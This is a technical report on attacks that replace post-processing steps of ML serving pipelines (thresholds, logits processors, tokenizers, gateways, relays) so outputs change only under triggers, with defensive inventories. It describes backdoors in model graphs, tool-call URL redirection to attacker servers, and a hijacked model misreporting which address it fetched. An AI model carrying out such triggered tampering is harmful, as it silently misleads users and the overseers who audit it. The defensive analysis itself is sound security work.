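# Replaced post-processing steps that change a model's outputs only under trigger conditions

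## What post-processing does and how a replaced step changes outputs

Post-processing is the software that turns what a machine-learning model computes (the raw output) into what a person or another program receives (the delivered output). For example, a model that screens insurance claims computes a number, but the insurer's payment system needs the word "approve" or "reject". A language model computes scores for fragments of words, but its user wants a paragraph. Each component that does part of this conversion is a post-processing step, and the ordered list of steps is the output path. The serving pipeline is all the software that a request and its answer pass through, including the output path.

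Someone who replaces or modifies one of these steps without authorisation can change the output the recipient gets while leaving the model unchanged. The altered step can behave exactly like the original until a chosen trigger condition is met. Inspecting the model won't reveal the tampering, because the model is intact. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) observes that current audits cover data and model files but not the environment that runs them, which is simply trusted.

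### From score to decision in a classifier

A claim arrives as a form with fields for the amount, the date, the type of damage and the repair garage. The model reads the form and returns a raw score for the claim's validity, say 0.80. This score need not be a probability, so a calibration step corrects it against past outcomes. If 62% of earlier claims with scores near 0.80 proved valid, the step turns 0.80 into 0.62. A threshold step compares 0.62 with a cut-off of 0.5 and produces a 1. A lookup table turns the 1 into "approve", which the payment system acts on.

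Only the first of these values comes from the model. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a chapter in the user guide of the widely used Python library scikit-learn, divides classification the same way, into the statistical problem of predicting probabilities and the decision problem of acting on them. The default cut-off in scikit-learn is a probability of 0.5 or a decision score of 0.0, and an operator can change it after training. The approval above becomes a rejection if someone moves the cut-off to 0.7, changes the calibration table to map 0.80 to 0.42, or swaps the two entries in the lookup table. None of these changes alters the weights (the numbers the model learned in training).

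The position of a step also limits the information it receives. A component after the threshold receives only a label, so it cannot distinguish a narrow approval from a clear one unless the pipeline also passes along the score.

### From token scores to text and actions in a language model

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in the answer the model computes one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Software then converts the logits s into probabilities:

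p(i) = exp(s_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ)

The temperature, τ, flattens or sharpens the probability distribution, and a sampler draws the next token from it. Suppose τ is 1 and there are only two possible tokens, "approve" with a logit of 2 and "reject" with a logit of 1. Their probabilities are about 73% and 27%. If a component adds 5 to the logit for "reject" before the draw, the probabilities become about 2% and 98%.

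Serving software has a standard place for such components. In vLLM, an open-source engine for running language models, the model computes the logits and the sampler then applies a series of "logits processors" to them. *Logits Processing*, part of NVIDIA's documentation for its Dynamo serving software, describes plug-ins that modify the logits at every decoding step, for instance to impose custom constraints on the answer. A vLLM processor can receive the prompt tokens and the tokens generated so far, so a trigger condition there could depend on both what the user asked and what the model has already written.

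Generation also runs in a loop, unlike classification. Each token the sampler picks becomes part of the model's input for the next one. If a replaced sampler changes the fifth token, the model computes all later logits from the altered text. One substitution can therefore redirect a whole answer, even though the recorded logits and the chosen token disagree at only one position. That disagreement may prove little, because a random draw sometimes picks an unlikely token. An investigator would need a record of the draw to distinguish a substitution from chance.

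After the model generates tokens, further steps convert them to text, parse out any structured parts, and filter or edit the result. A gateway, a service that forwards requests to one or more models, may then carry the answer to the user. The structured parts matter most when an agent program acts on the answer, because they include tool calls, which specify actions for the program to carry out. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the text that a developer reads from the fields that the agent executes. Editing only those fields changes the action and can leave the explanation unchanged. They point out that safety training does not help against such edits, because it constrains what the model generates, while the agent executes whatever it receives.

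### The attack defined

Let y be the raw output and c the context, meaning the request and everything else that the step can read. The honest step computes

z = g(y, c)

The replaced step computes

z = a(y, c) if T(y, c) holds, and z = g(y, c) otherwise

T is the trigger condition and a is the attacker's substitute for the honest computation. If a step uses randomness, as a sampler does, c includes the random draw, so g is deterministic. If several steps follow one another, g can stand for the whole output path, and replacing any one step replaces g. The definition also covers a gateway that only forwards responses, because its honest g returns the response unchanged.

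The condition can depend on anything in y or c, such as a field of the request. It can also depend on the output, so that the step alters only rejections, for example, and every change goes in the same direction. If the condition depends on the user's identity, only the targeted users' answers change. If it depends on the date, the step may work correctly for months after it is installed. The condition can also depend on a request count, but then the step has to keep a tally between requests, and the same request sent twice may get two different answers.

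The trigger rate, p, is the share of requests for which the trigger condition T holds. The original and replacement steps give the same output whenever T is false, so they can differ on at most a fraction p of requests. The replacement can therefore change the accuracy, the approval rate, or any other proportion of requests by at most p.

Earlier work on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger switches on, has nearly the same form. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) defines a backdoored model as one that performs its main task on ordinary inputs and a second, adversarial task on inputs that pass a yes-or-no test. That test uses only the input, whereas T can also use the answer, the account and the clock. The backdoored model also has to learn both tasks in one set of weights. The tasks conflict on the triggering inputs, so if a trigger occurs naturally,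 those inputs must be a small share of all inputs or the model will do badly at one of the tasks. A few lines of ordinary code avoid this trade-off because they can run the original function whenever T is false.

*DeepPayload* (2021) describes an attack modelled on the "if" statement in conventional programs. The attack adds two parts to a finished model: a small trained network that detects the trigger, and a conditional module that passes on either the original output or the attacker's. The trained detector is the weak part, with a detection rate of up to 93.5% according to *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a systematic review. A replaced post-processing step that compares a text field with a stored value has no comparable error rate.

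### A running example

Suppose an insurer's classifier approves or rejects 200,000 claims a day, and an attacker has replaced its threshold step. The new step flips the decision on any claim with a certain value in one field, such as the code of one repair garage, and treats every other claim as before. If 20 claims a day have that value, the trigger rate is 1 in 10,000.

If all 20 original decisions were right, the flips make all of them wrong, and overall accuracy falls by 0.01 percentage points, the largest possible change. If 19 of the 20 were right, the flips make those 19 wrong and correct the other, for a net loss of 18 correct decisions, or 0.009 points. In that case, accuracy on the 20 claims drops from 95% to 5%. The attack would hardly change a daily accuracy figure, and a random sample of a thousand claims would probably contain none of the affected ones.

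The attacker in this example never has to submit a claim, because ordinary customers of the garage supply the trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe a trained backdoor that works the same way, in which a model rates every review containing a certain name as positive. Other triggers are secret, and only the attacker can produce them. *ImpNet* (2022), which hides a backdoor in the code that a compiler generates from a model, uses an image trigger with 300 bits of entropy, so the chance of it appearing by accident is around 1 in 2^300. The two designs call for different defences, because a naturally occurring trigger harms people every day and leaves a growing set of wrong decisions to find, while a secret one leaves no altered outputs until the attacker first uses it.

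### How the attack differs from other attacks on AI systems

Several better-known attacks can produce the same wrong answer, but they differ in what the attacker must control and where an investigator would find traces.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Raw output when the attack works | Where evidence remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced post-processing step | One component on the output path | What the sound model computes | In the component's code, and in records where the delivered output does not follow from the raw output |
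| Backdoor trained into weights | Training data, training code or the weights | Already wrong | In the weights, and sometimes in the training data |
| Prompt injection | Text that the model reads, in the request or in a document it retrieves | Already follows the injected instructions | In the logged prompt and the retrieved documents |
| Crafted input | The input itself | Already wrong | In the submitted input |

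The third column suggests a way to tell these attacks apart. An investigator can copy the weights from the live server, load them elsewhere with trusted software around them, and resubmit the recorded request with its full context. A trained backdoor, an injected prompt or a crafted image should reproduce the bad result, because the fault is in the model or its input. If a replaced step caused the bad result, the result disappears when the trusted software runs instead. The comparison is less conclusive for language models, because random sampling can change an answer even without an attacker.

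Some published attacks are borderline cases. *ImpNet* leaves the original weights unchanged, so they would pass the comparison above, but its compiled model computes a wrong raw output, which makes the attack a backdoor. Rahaman and colleagues built a malicious module that can, among other things, change the logits of a clean, deployed model. If the change happens after the network has finished computing the logits, it counts as a replaced step under the definition here. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* describes an equivalent attack on the input side, in which malicious code alters image parameters during preprocessing. The code needs no knowledge of the model, which then computes correctly on the altered image.

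Existing taxonomies don't fit replaced post-processing code well. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, lists six capabilities that an attacker on a predictive system might have. The closest is "source code control", which covers changes to the learning algorithm's code and to third-party libraries. The taxonomy links this capability to planting backdoors, particularly when an outside party does the training, but omits it from the list for generative systems. It also leaves attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies. That division is reasonable, since replacing a software component is an old kind of attack, but a team that works only from the AI taxonomy could miss the output path altogether.

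### OWASP's "output integrity attack"

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community that publishes security guidance, calls the broader problem an "output integrity attack". Its *Machine Learning Security Top 10* (OWASP, 2023) lists this attack as ML09:2023 and defines it as modifying a model's output to change its behaviour or harm the system that uses it. In the example scenario, an attacker alters the output of a hospital's diagnostic model, and patients receive the wrong treatment. Possible attackers include insiders and third parties with access to the model's inputs and outputs.

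The category is wider than the attack defined above because it also covers tampering on the network and does not require a trigger condition. OWASP scores the hospital scenario as easy to exploit and moderately detectable, but cautions that the scores are only a sample for that scenario. A version that altered one diagnosis in 10,000 would presumably be harder to notice. The category's name is not settled. OWASP labels the list a draft under frequent modification, and *Runtime conventional security threats*, a chapter of its separate AI Exchange, files compromised output logic under "direct runtime model poisoning". That chapter separates protection of the stored parameters from protection of the input and output logic, which matters because a team can have the first without the second.

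### Hashes and digital signatures

The first remedy OWASP lists for ML09 is to use cryptographic hashes and digital signatures. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a short value, which for SHA-256 is 256 bits. The same file always gives the same value, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file that matches it. Comparing a file's hash with a trusted reference therefore reveals any change, provided the attacker could not change the reference too. To create a digital signature, the signer combines the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the private key's owner signed exactly those bytes.

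Either tool can protect the code of a post-processing step or an individual output, but the two uses verify different things. A valid signature on a software package identifies who released it. As Rahaman and colleagues note, it does not show what the package does to a model's data once it runs, so a malicious component from a trusted publisher passes the check. The signature also does not show that the signed package is the one now running. Attestation is meant to show this, through a hardware-signed statement of exactly which code is running in a protected environment. A signature on an output can reveal only changes made after signing, so a pipeline that signs after the replaced step signs the altered answer. Luo and colleagues therefore have the model provider sign the fields that an agent will execute, before the response reaches any intermediary. A small program on the user's machine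 then checks the signature before the agent acts.

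## Finding every component that can change an output, and who can replace it

To protect the output path, an operator first needs a list of what is on it. Tracing one delivered output back to the model is a better way to build that list than starting from architecture diagrams, which show the services a team meant to build and usually leave out plug-ins, default settings and libraries installed as dependencies of other libraries.

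For the insurer's classifier, the operator starts from the word "approve" in the payment system and traces it back through the lookup table, the threshold step and the calibration step to the model's score. At each step the operator records which code or data file did the conversion, where the process loaded it from, which accounts can write to that location, and what else the step could read.

Many pipelines have more than one path. Streamed answers may pass through different code from complete ones, a gateway may switch to a second provider when the first fails, and a cache may return a stored answer without calling the model. Each path needs to be traced separately, because an attacker could replace a step that only one path uses.

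The trace finds the code that is supposed to handle outputs, but other code in the same process can interfere with it. Much of this software is written in Python, where any package loaded into a process can redefine another package's functions. For example, a date-formatting library could replace the threshold function without appearing on the output path. Python also runs certain startup files every time it launches, and attackers used such files in both 2026 compromises described below. The inventory therefore needs, for each process, a second list of everything installed in its environment.

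### Operations inside the exported model graph

Teams often deploy a trained model as a file in a format such as ONNX, which stores the network as a graph of connected operations (multiply, add, compare). The same file can also include post-processing steps that run after the network itself. A classifier's graph may end by picking the highest-scoring class and looking up its label, and an object detector's graph often ends with a filter that removes overlapping boxes.

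An operation in the graph can read any value the graph connects to it, including the input features and the raw scores. Standard operations can't read the user's account or the clock unless the pipeline passes those in as inputs. ONNX has comparison and conditional operations, so a graph can contain a trigger condition without any conventional code. *DeepPayload* added a conditional module of this kind. A graph can also use custom operations, which come from separate compiled libraries and can do anything the process that loads them can do.

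Serving consoles typically show a model's name, version and input and output formats, but not its operations, so an operator has to open the file in a graph viewer to see them. A hash of the weights alone won't detect a changed operation. Large ONNX models store their weights in separate files, so hashing only the graph file may not detect changed weights.

### Samplers and logits processors

An operator can add a custom logits processor to vLLM by naming it when the server starts. An installed Python package can also declare one in its metadata, and vLLM loads it at startup. The launch command doesn't mention processors loaded this way, so the inventory has to include the plug-ins that installed packages declare.

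A logits processor doesn't normally receive the user's account name, but it can read the prompt. Prompts often contain names, claim numbers and dates, and a trigger condition can use any of these.

Sampling also depends on data files. Many model repositories include a file of default generation settings, such as the temperature, which vLLM applies by default when a request doesn't set its own. Changing this file alters sampling for every such request. The change can make answers more random but can't add a trigger condition. A team that reviews only code won't notice it. vLLM has no administration console, so operators have to check launch settings, startup logs and the installed files.

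### Conversion of tokens to text

The tokenizer splits a prompt into numbered tokens and turns the model's output tokens back into text. For models in the Hugging Face format, a data file next to the weights holds the vocabulary and the rules for joining tokens. Changing an entry in that file can turn one word into another in the delivered text. A scanner that looks for executable code won't detect the change because the file contains no code.

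An attacker who replaces only the tokenizer's data file faces two limits. The rules for joining tokens into text operate only on the answer's tokens, so the trigger condition can depend on what the model wrote but not on who asked. A changed vocabulary entry may also cause the software to encode the same word wrongly in prompts, which makes the change easier to notice. Replacing the tokenizer's code removes both limits. Some model repositories supply their own tokenizer code, which loads if the operator has allowed it.

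Serving software usually reports the model's name but not whether its tokenizer files have changed. A team that hashes only the large weight files leaves the tokenizer files unprotected.

### Server handlers and transformer services

NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server loads everything it serves from a folder called the model repository. A "model" in that folder can be a neural network or a Python script. An "ensemble" chains several models, so the insurer's threshold could be a short script that Triton lists as a separate model. The script receives values from the ensemble and can also use anything else its process can reach, such as the clock or the network.

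Triton reports the names, versions and readiness of its models, so an operator can see that a threshold step exists but not what its script does. By default, Triton loads the repository at startup and ignores later changes. In polling mode, it repeatedly checks the repository and loads any changes, so anyone who can write to the repository can replace a step without a restart or a deployment.

KServe runs models on Kubernetes, a system that manages software containers across many machines. Each KServe service has a predictor, which runs the model, and can have a transformer, a separate container that receives the request, calls the predictor and processes the answer. This transformer is unrelated to the neural network design of the same name. Because it receives the request, a replaced transformer can base its trigger condition on any field or header that reaches it, which may include the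 caller's identity.

Kubernetes downloads the transformer's container image from a registry, using the name in the service definition. Operators can see this name in their Kubernetes tools, but if it ends in a tag such as "latest", someone with access to the registry can move the tag to a different image. A digest, which is a hash of the image, identifies one exact build. Someone who can edit the service definition can also add a transformer where none existed, which shows up as an extra container.

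vLLM's own web server has a similar opening. An operator can add middleware, code that wraps every request and response, by naming it at launch.

### Output parsers and safety filters

A parser extracts structured fields from the generated text. vLLM includes tool-call parsers for several model families and can load another from a Python file that the operator names. The parser reads the full text and the request, then creates the fields that an agent executes.

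Safety filters are harder to monitor because they are meant to change answers. A privacy filter masks names and a content filter blocks some replies, so a difference between the text before and after the filter is normal, and the operator has to know which differences the filter's rules allow. Some filters are themselves small classifiers with a threshold, so the operator also has to trace how their outputs are produced.

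LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, calls its filters guardrails. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* (2026) explains that administrators can upload a guardrail as Python code, which the gateway compiles and runs on requests. The code receives the request data as well as the text. In March 2026, LiteLLM (2026) reported a bug in which the gateway's logs could include callers' API keys in plain text when a custom guardrail returned the full request data. A malicious guardrail with the same data could use a customer's key to select that customer's requests. Operators can review the guardrails registered on a gateway, and Obsidian Security recommends reviewing every custom one.

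### Gateway callbacks

LiteLLM gives applications a single interface to more than 100 model providers, and also manages keys, budgets and logs. Its callbacks can run at several points during a request. They receive every prompt and answer that passes through and can rewrite either. Obsidian Security used this ability to attack a coding agent in a demonstration.

The gateway loads callbacks from its configuration. Those listed in the configuration file never appear in the administration console, so an operator who checks only the console will miss them. An attacker who can run code on the server could also edit the gateway's own program files, and reading the configuration file wouldn't reveal that change. Obsidian Security therefore advises operators to verify the deployed code along with the configuration.

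A change in a gateway may not be visible in the answers. A faulty update in July 2026 caused two versions of the LiteLLM gateway to rearrange some requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for six days. This stopped the provider from reusing earlier work, but the answers stayed correct. According to LiteLLM, the only symptoms were daily bills two to three times as high and a lower cache hit rate, which fell from roughly 90% to between 25% and 45% for the customers who reported it. A malicious change that altered few answers and cost nothing extra would not have caused even those symptoms.

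### Third-party relays

When an outside company runs the gateway, the customer can't inspect any of its code. A relay reads prompts, answers, tool calls and keys in plain text. Encrypting the connection doesn't prevent this, because the encrypted connection ends at the relay, which opens a new one to the next service.

A request may pass through several relays before it reaches a model. Customers usually configure only the first and can't see the rest, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* (2026), which summarizes a study that found relays altering tool calls. One malicious relay can change a tool call without the others detecting it, and the customer's agent accepts the altered call if its format is still valid.

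The relay's operator can change outputs without breaking in or stealing a password, because the customer already sends its traffic through the relay. A cheap reseller of model access can do the same, though the customer may not think of the reseller as a component. The inventory has to list everything behind the first relay as unknown.

### A compromised package: LiteLLM in March 2026

Other attackers must first gain access, for example through a package that the operator installs. On 24 March 2026, someone published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The first appeared at 10:39 UTC. According to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), PyPI quarantined both after about 40 minutes, and the packages were gone by 16:00.

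LiteLLM version 1.82.7 carried the malicious code in the gateway's main server file, so the code ran only when a program loaded that file. Version 1.82.8 added a Python startup file. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing this version was enough to trigger the code, even if no program imported LiteLLM.

The code searched for cloud credentials, SSH keys, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, then sent them to a domain unconnected with the project. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes a credential stealer and reports no altered outputs. The attacker could still have altered them, because the malicious code was in a server file of the gateway that handles every request and answer. The case is therefore evidence that an outsider can reach this part of the output path.

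LiteLLM believes the compromise began with Trivy, a security scanner that its build system used. A malicious Trivy release had appeared on 19 March, and Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) attributes both attacks to the same group. The attacker then appears to have uploaded the malicious packages straight to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process. Help Net Security attributes the compromise to dependency confusion, in which an installer picks up a public package instead of a private one with the same name. LiteLLM's account is more convincing because the malicious versions appeared on the project's real PyPI page.

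The public source code stayed clean, so an operator who reviewed only the code on GitHub would have found nothing (*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, 2026). Exposure depended on how each operator installed the package. LiteLLM found that users of its official container image were safe because the image specified exact versions of its dependencies. Teams that installed LiteLLM without specifying a version were exposed, as were teams that had never chosen LiteLLM but used another package, such as an agent framework, that brought it in.

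The consequences lasted well beyond the 40 minutes. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security firm Hudson Rock linked an archive of the stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains. *AI Autopsy* (Williams, 2026) reports that the security firm Wiz saw attackers exploring victims' cloud accounts within 24 hours of the theft in some cases. Anyone with a stolen Kubernetes token that has sufficient rights could replace a KServe transformer, so credentials stolen from one company can lead to a replaced step at another.

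### A model repository that carries code: the diffusers flaws

Repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public host for AI models, can contain Python files as well as weights. Hugging Face's libraries are supposed to run unreviewed code from a repository only if the user sets an option called trust_remote_code. On 27 July 2026, Zafran Security published details of three flaws that let code bypass this check in diffusers, a library for image-generating models that is downloaded roughly seven million times a month.

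All three had the same cause: the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes how each worked:

- CVE-2026-44827 came from a quirk in how the loader built a filename. When the user asked for no custom pipeline, the loader turned Python's empty value, None, into the filename "None.py". It then ran that file if the repository contained one. The check took a different route through the code and didn't flag the file.
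- CVE-2026-45804 used the gap between two downloads. The library fetched and checked the configuration first, then made a second request. An attacker who changed the configuration in between, a window of about 0.3 seconds in Zafran's tests, could get new code to run. It worked only on a first download. The owner of a popular repository could still catch some users by making the change briefly and then reversing it.
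- CVE-2026-44513 covered three more variants. One skipped the check entirely when the library loaded a model from a local copy.

The last variant is awkward for careful teams, who often keep local copies precisely to avoid surprises from the public site.

A custom pipeline in diffusers can define the whole sequence from prompt to finished image, including the steps after the neural network has run. Malicious code in the pipeline could therefore supply its own post-processing step rather than having to find and modify an existing one. Zafran's findings show that attackers could have used this route, but they don't document anyone using it to alter images.

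Zafran reported the first two flaws on 19 March, and on 1 May Hugging Face released a corrected version, 0.38.0, which moved the check to the point where the code loads. Pinning every dependency to a set version protected LiteLLM's container users in March, but here it would have kept a team on the vulnerable release until someone upgraded. Zafran also found a similar flaw in transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models, and Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged it.

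### A stolen administrator account

A gateway's administrator can often replace a step using the gateway's own tools. *LLM Heist*, an August 2026 post on the security blog Embrace The Red, shows that administrator rights suffice without a software flaw. LiteLLM administrators, for example, can install guardrail code and register tool servers that the gateway starts as programs on its own machine. Obsidian Security used tool server registration to run commands on version 1.88.0, which was released after the flaws it had reported were fixed. The company calls this a design trade-off, not a bug, and advises treating the administrator role as equivalent to full access to the gateway's server.

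Updating the software doesn't close this route, so the main defense is protecting the administrator's credentials. Attackers are already trying to get them. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* records attempts to log in with default and placeholder master keys and to create new administrator accounts. Some attempts were clumsy, including one that used a JavaScript technique with no effect on a Python program, but the simpler attempts would have succeeded against a gateway that still had its default key.

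Several flaws in 2026 also gave administrator powers to people who weren't administrators.

| Flaw in LiteLLM | What the attacker needed | What it opened | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-35029 | Any account, even read-only | Changes to the running configuration, and through them Python code loaded from cloud storage | 1.83.0 (LiteLLM) or 1.83.9 (Check Point) |
| CVE-2026-47101, 47102 and 40217, used together | An ordinary user account | The administrator role and code execution on the server | 1.83.14 |
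| CVE-2026-48710 | No account, in deployments that met three conditions | Protected management functions | 1.84.0 |

The security firm Check Point described the first flaw in October 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities* and ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* both give Check Point's figure for the corrected version. LiteLLM (2026) had listed the same flaw as fixed in 1.83.0. The higher number, 1.83.9, is safer to act on, but that version still doesn't fix the flaws in the other two rows. On an unpatched gateway, the "who can change it" column has to include every account holder and, under the conditions for the last flaw, people with no account.

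### Deployment rights, held or stolen

Someone who is allowed to release software can replace a post-processing step as part of their normal work, and so can an outsider with that person's credentials. The system's records may show the same account name in both cases. LiteLLM's second compromise of 2026 happened this way. On 21 October, the project's own release pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0.

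After the March attack, the company had tightened its release process by signing its container images and allowing publication only from an account tied to one laptop in the office. But earlier that week, it had temporarily widened release rights so two engineers could deliver daily fixes, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, a German report on the case.

The attacker had access tokens belonging to three engineers. One was an owner of the organisation's GitHub account, and the attacker used that engineer's token to switch off the protection on the code and change the build instructions. The build then took its source from "Berri-AI/litellm", a lookalike of the real "BerriAI/litellm". The attacker approved the release with a second engineer's account and deleted the build logs with the third's. LiteLLM later found parts of its first statements inaccurate and published a correction on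 23 October, so some details in early press reports may be wrong. LiteLLM still says its own pipeline produced the malicious version.

The tokens probably came from a gateway, an internal copy of LiteLLM's own software that was reachable from the internet. LiteLLM suspects the attacker got in through a recently patched flaw. Help Net Security explains that Claude Code sometimes included a user's GitHub token in the body of a response, and the gateway's logs had kept those responses. People who can read a gateway's logs may therefore have deployment rights that no access list shows.

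This time the official container images were affected too. For about two and a half hours, tags including "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to the malicious build. Whenever Python started, the build's code ran and stole credentials. The build also included a component that kept checking a file on GitHub for an address to download more code from. The file was empty when the security firm Socket looked at it on 21 October. If the attacker had later added an address, the component could have installed a replaced post-processing step on any infected gateway.

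### An inventory for a small pipeline

Suppose the insurer adds an assistant for its claims staff. A language model reads a claim, drafts a letter to the customer and produces a tool call that sets the payment. The model runs on vLLM inside KServe, and answers reach staff through a LiteLLM gateway. If the insurer's own servers are busy, the gateway sends the request to an outside relay.

The inventory below has one row for each component that could change the letter or the payment. The insurer's release engineers appear in several rows, so one stolen token from that team could affect several steps. The relay is the only component where the insurer can't detect a change by examining its own systems. If the insurer can't get a signed answer or an independent record from the model provider, it could keep payment decisions off the fallback route.

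| Component | Source | Who can change it | How a change would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model graph, weights and generation settings | Company copy of a Hugging Face repository | Machine-learning team; anyone who can write to that storage; the publisher, at the next download | The hash of a file differs from the approved one |
| Tokenizer files | The same repository | The same people | The hash differs, or a trusted tokenizer turns the recorded tokens into different text |
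| Logits processor that enforces the letter format | In-house Python package in the vLLM image | Release engineers | The package hash or the list of declared plug-ins differs; a trusted copy gives different scores for the same recorded input |
| Tool-call parser | Python file in the vLLM image | Release engineers | The image digest changes; the approved parser gives a different tool call from the stored text |
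| KServe transformer that adds the letterhead | Container image in the company registry | Release engineers; anyone who can edit the service definition or move a tag | Kubernetes shows a different digest or an extra container |
| Privacy filter | Custom guardrail stored by the gateway | Gateway administrators | The stored code differs from the reviewed copy, or the filter changes more than the names it should mask |
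| Gateway program | LiteLLM container image | The LiteLLM project; release engineers; anyone who can run code on the server | The image digest or the installed files differ from the approved ones |
| Gateway callbacks | Configuration file and Python files on the server | Server administrators; anyone who can run code on the server | The files differ from the approved copies; the administration console shows nothing |
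| Other packages in each Python process | PyPI, often through another package | Each package's publisher; release engineers | An unexpected package or startup file appears, or a hash differs from the approved list |
| Fallback relay | Outside company | The relay's operator, and the operators of any relays behind it | Nothing on the insurer's systems changes; the answer differs from the provider's record or fails a signature check |

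## What replaced steps have done in experiments

Researchers have altered several kinds of component from that inventory: model files, model graphs, tokenizers, gateways and relays. Most of these experiments are demonstrations, which show that a change is possible but not how often it succeeds. A few studies ran hundreds or thousands of trials. In some experiments the altered component acted only under a trigger condition, while in others it changed every output it handled, so a success rate from one kind may not apply to the other.

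### Changing a model as it loads

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and many teams have used it to distribute models. A pickle file contains instructions that Python executes to rebuild the saved object, so someone who adds instructions to the file can run code on any machine that loads it. In June 2024, Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* introduced Sleepy Pickle, a technique that uses the added code to alter the model in memory instead of attacking the machine.

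The attacker needs the victim's program to load one malicious pickle file, which the attacker could plant by tampering with a download. The file doesn't have to contain the model, because its code can alter a model that the same program loads from elsewhere. The code can change the model's weights without replacing any step, or it can replace the functions that run the model with the attacker's own versions.

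Trail of Bits, a security firm, built three examples. In the first, the code checked the computer's timezone and then edited a small part of the weights of GPT-2-XL, an older language model, to make it recommend drinking bleach for flu. The timezone was a trigger condition, but the code checked it only once, when the model was loaded, and the bad advice then came from the model itself.

The other two examples did not change the weights. One replaced the function that runs the model with a version that recorded users' documents. When a secret word appeared in a later document, the function returned everything it had collected. The other added malicious links to a model's summaries and had no trigger condition. Trail of Bits gave no success rates for any of them.

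These changes exist only in the running process, so inspecting the stored weights doesn't reveal them. But the pickle file still contains the added instructions, and its hash would differ from a clean original's.

### Conditional logic in a model's graph

Many teams have moved from pickle to formats such as ONNX, which don't run arbitrary Python code. In *ShadowLogic*, Wickens, Schulz and Bonner (2024) showed that an attacker can put a trigger condition in such a file using only the format's ordinary operations. The attacker has to edit the file before the victim deploys it, but needs no training data and does no training. The three researchers work at HiddenLayer, which sells security tools for AI.

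The researchers first targeted ResNet, a common image classifier. They added a branch to its graph that checked for pure red pixels and, if it found any, pushed the final scores towards one class. The model classified all 11 test images as "tench", a kind of fish, when they had a red square in the corner. Without the square, the same images kept their original labels.

Two other examples used the model's own output as the trigger. One changed every "German shepherd" to "Pomeranian". The other altered YOLO, a system that finds objects in video, so that it stopped reporting a person whenever it detected both a person and a cup. An intruder could trigger this by carrying a cup past the camera, without touching the video feed. Anyone else carrying a cup would also trigger it, so the camera's owner might notice.

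A language model is harder to alter this way because it produces one token at a time, and the full prompt enters the graph only at the first step. Wickens and colleagues dealt with this in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini by storing a marker in the model's cache, which holds intermediate results carried from one token to the next. After the trigger word appeared, the marker kept the added logic active until the model had produced the attacker's entire sentence. A graph can therefore keep a record of a trigger without outside storage, at least within one answer.

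These were small demonstrations. In *Persistent Backdoors*, Ring and Divyanshu (2025) took measurements on a classifier that decides whether an image contains a person. They added logic that forced the answer "no person" when a red square was present, and compared it with a conventional backdoor they had trained into the weights. They then trained both altered models further on clean data, as a company might after downloading a model.

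| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attacker's answer on images with the red square |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.77% | 36.16% |
| With added logic | 76.77% | 100% |
| With added logic, after further training | 77.43% | 100% |
| With trained backdoor | 67.39% | 73.82% |
| With trained backdoor, after further training | 77.32% | 35.68% |

After the network computes its scores, the added logic outputs either those scores or a fixed pair of its own. This matches the definition of a replaced step, even though the step is inside the model file. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed exactly the same, as expected when the altered component passes the original result through, whereas the trained backdoor lowered accuracy by more than nine percentage points.

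Further training seems to have removed the trained backdoor completely. Afterward, the model gave the attacker's answer on 35.68% of the images with a red square. The original model, which had no backdoor, had a rate of 36.16% in Ring and Divyanshu's first row, presumably through ordinary errors. Ring and Divyanshu describe the trained backdoor as more than halved. The added logic survived further training because training adjusts weights, and the logic didn't depend on any. It also survived conversion to ONNX and to TensorRT, NVIDIA's format for fast execution.

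*ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025), a later paper with the same title as the original post, applied a triggered edit to the inner layers of two language models, which counts as a backdoor under the definition used here. The measured slowdown was only 1.2%.

### Redirecting tool calls from the model's own files

When the changed output is a tool call rather than a label, it can do more than mislead a reader, because a program acts on it. In *Agentic ShadowLogic*, Divyanshu (2026) edited the graph of Phi-4, a Microsoft model that can call tools, so that it changed web addresses in those calls. As before, the attacker must be able to alter a model file that someone else will download.

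The added logic tracked whether the model was inside a tool call and monitored the scores for the next token. When the model was about to write a web address in a tool call, the logic raised the scores of the attacker's chosen tokens so high that the sampler had to pick them. The agent then sent its request to the attacker's server, which recorded it and forwarded it to the real site. The user received the expected page, and the accompanying text named the original address.

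Every user who asks the agent to fetch a page sets off this trigger; no secret phrase or malicious input is needed. The attacker collects whatever the requests contain, including any passwords or access keys in the URLs.

In a second demonstration, the attacker's server added a hidden instruction to the page it returned. When the user asked which address the model had really fetched, the model gave the original address. A single altered output had brought attacker-written text into the model's input. An investigator who found only that text might mistake the incident for an ordinary prompt injection. Divyanshu reported no success rate for either demonstration.

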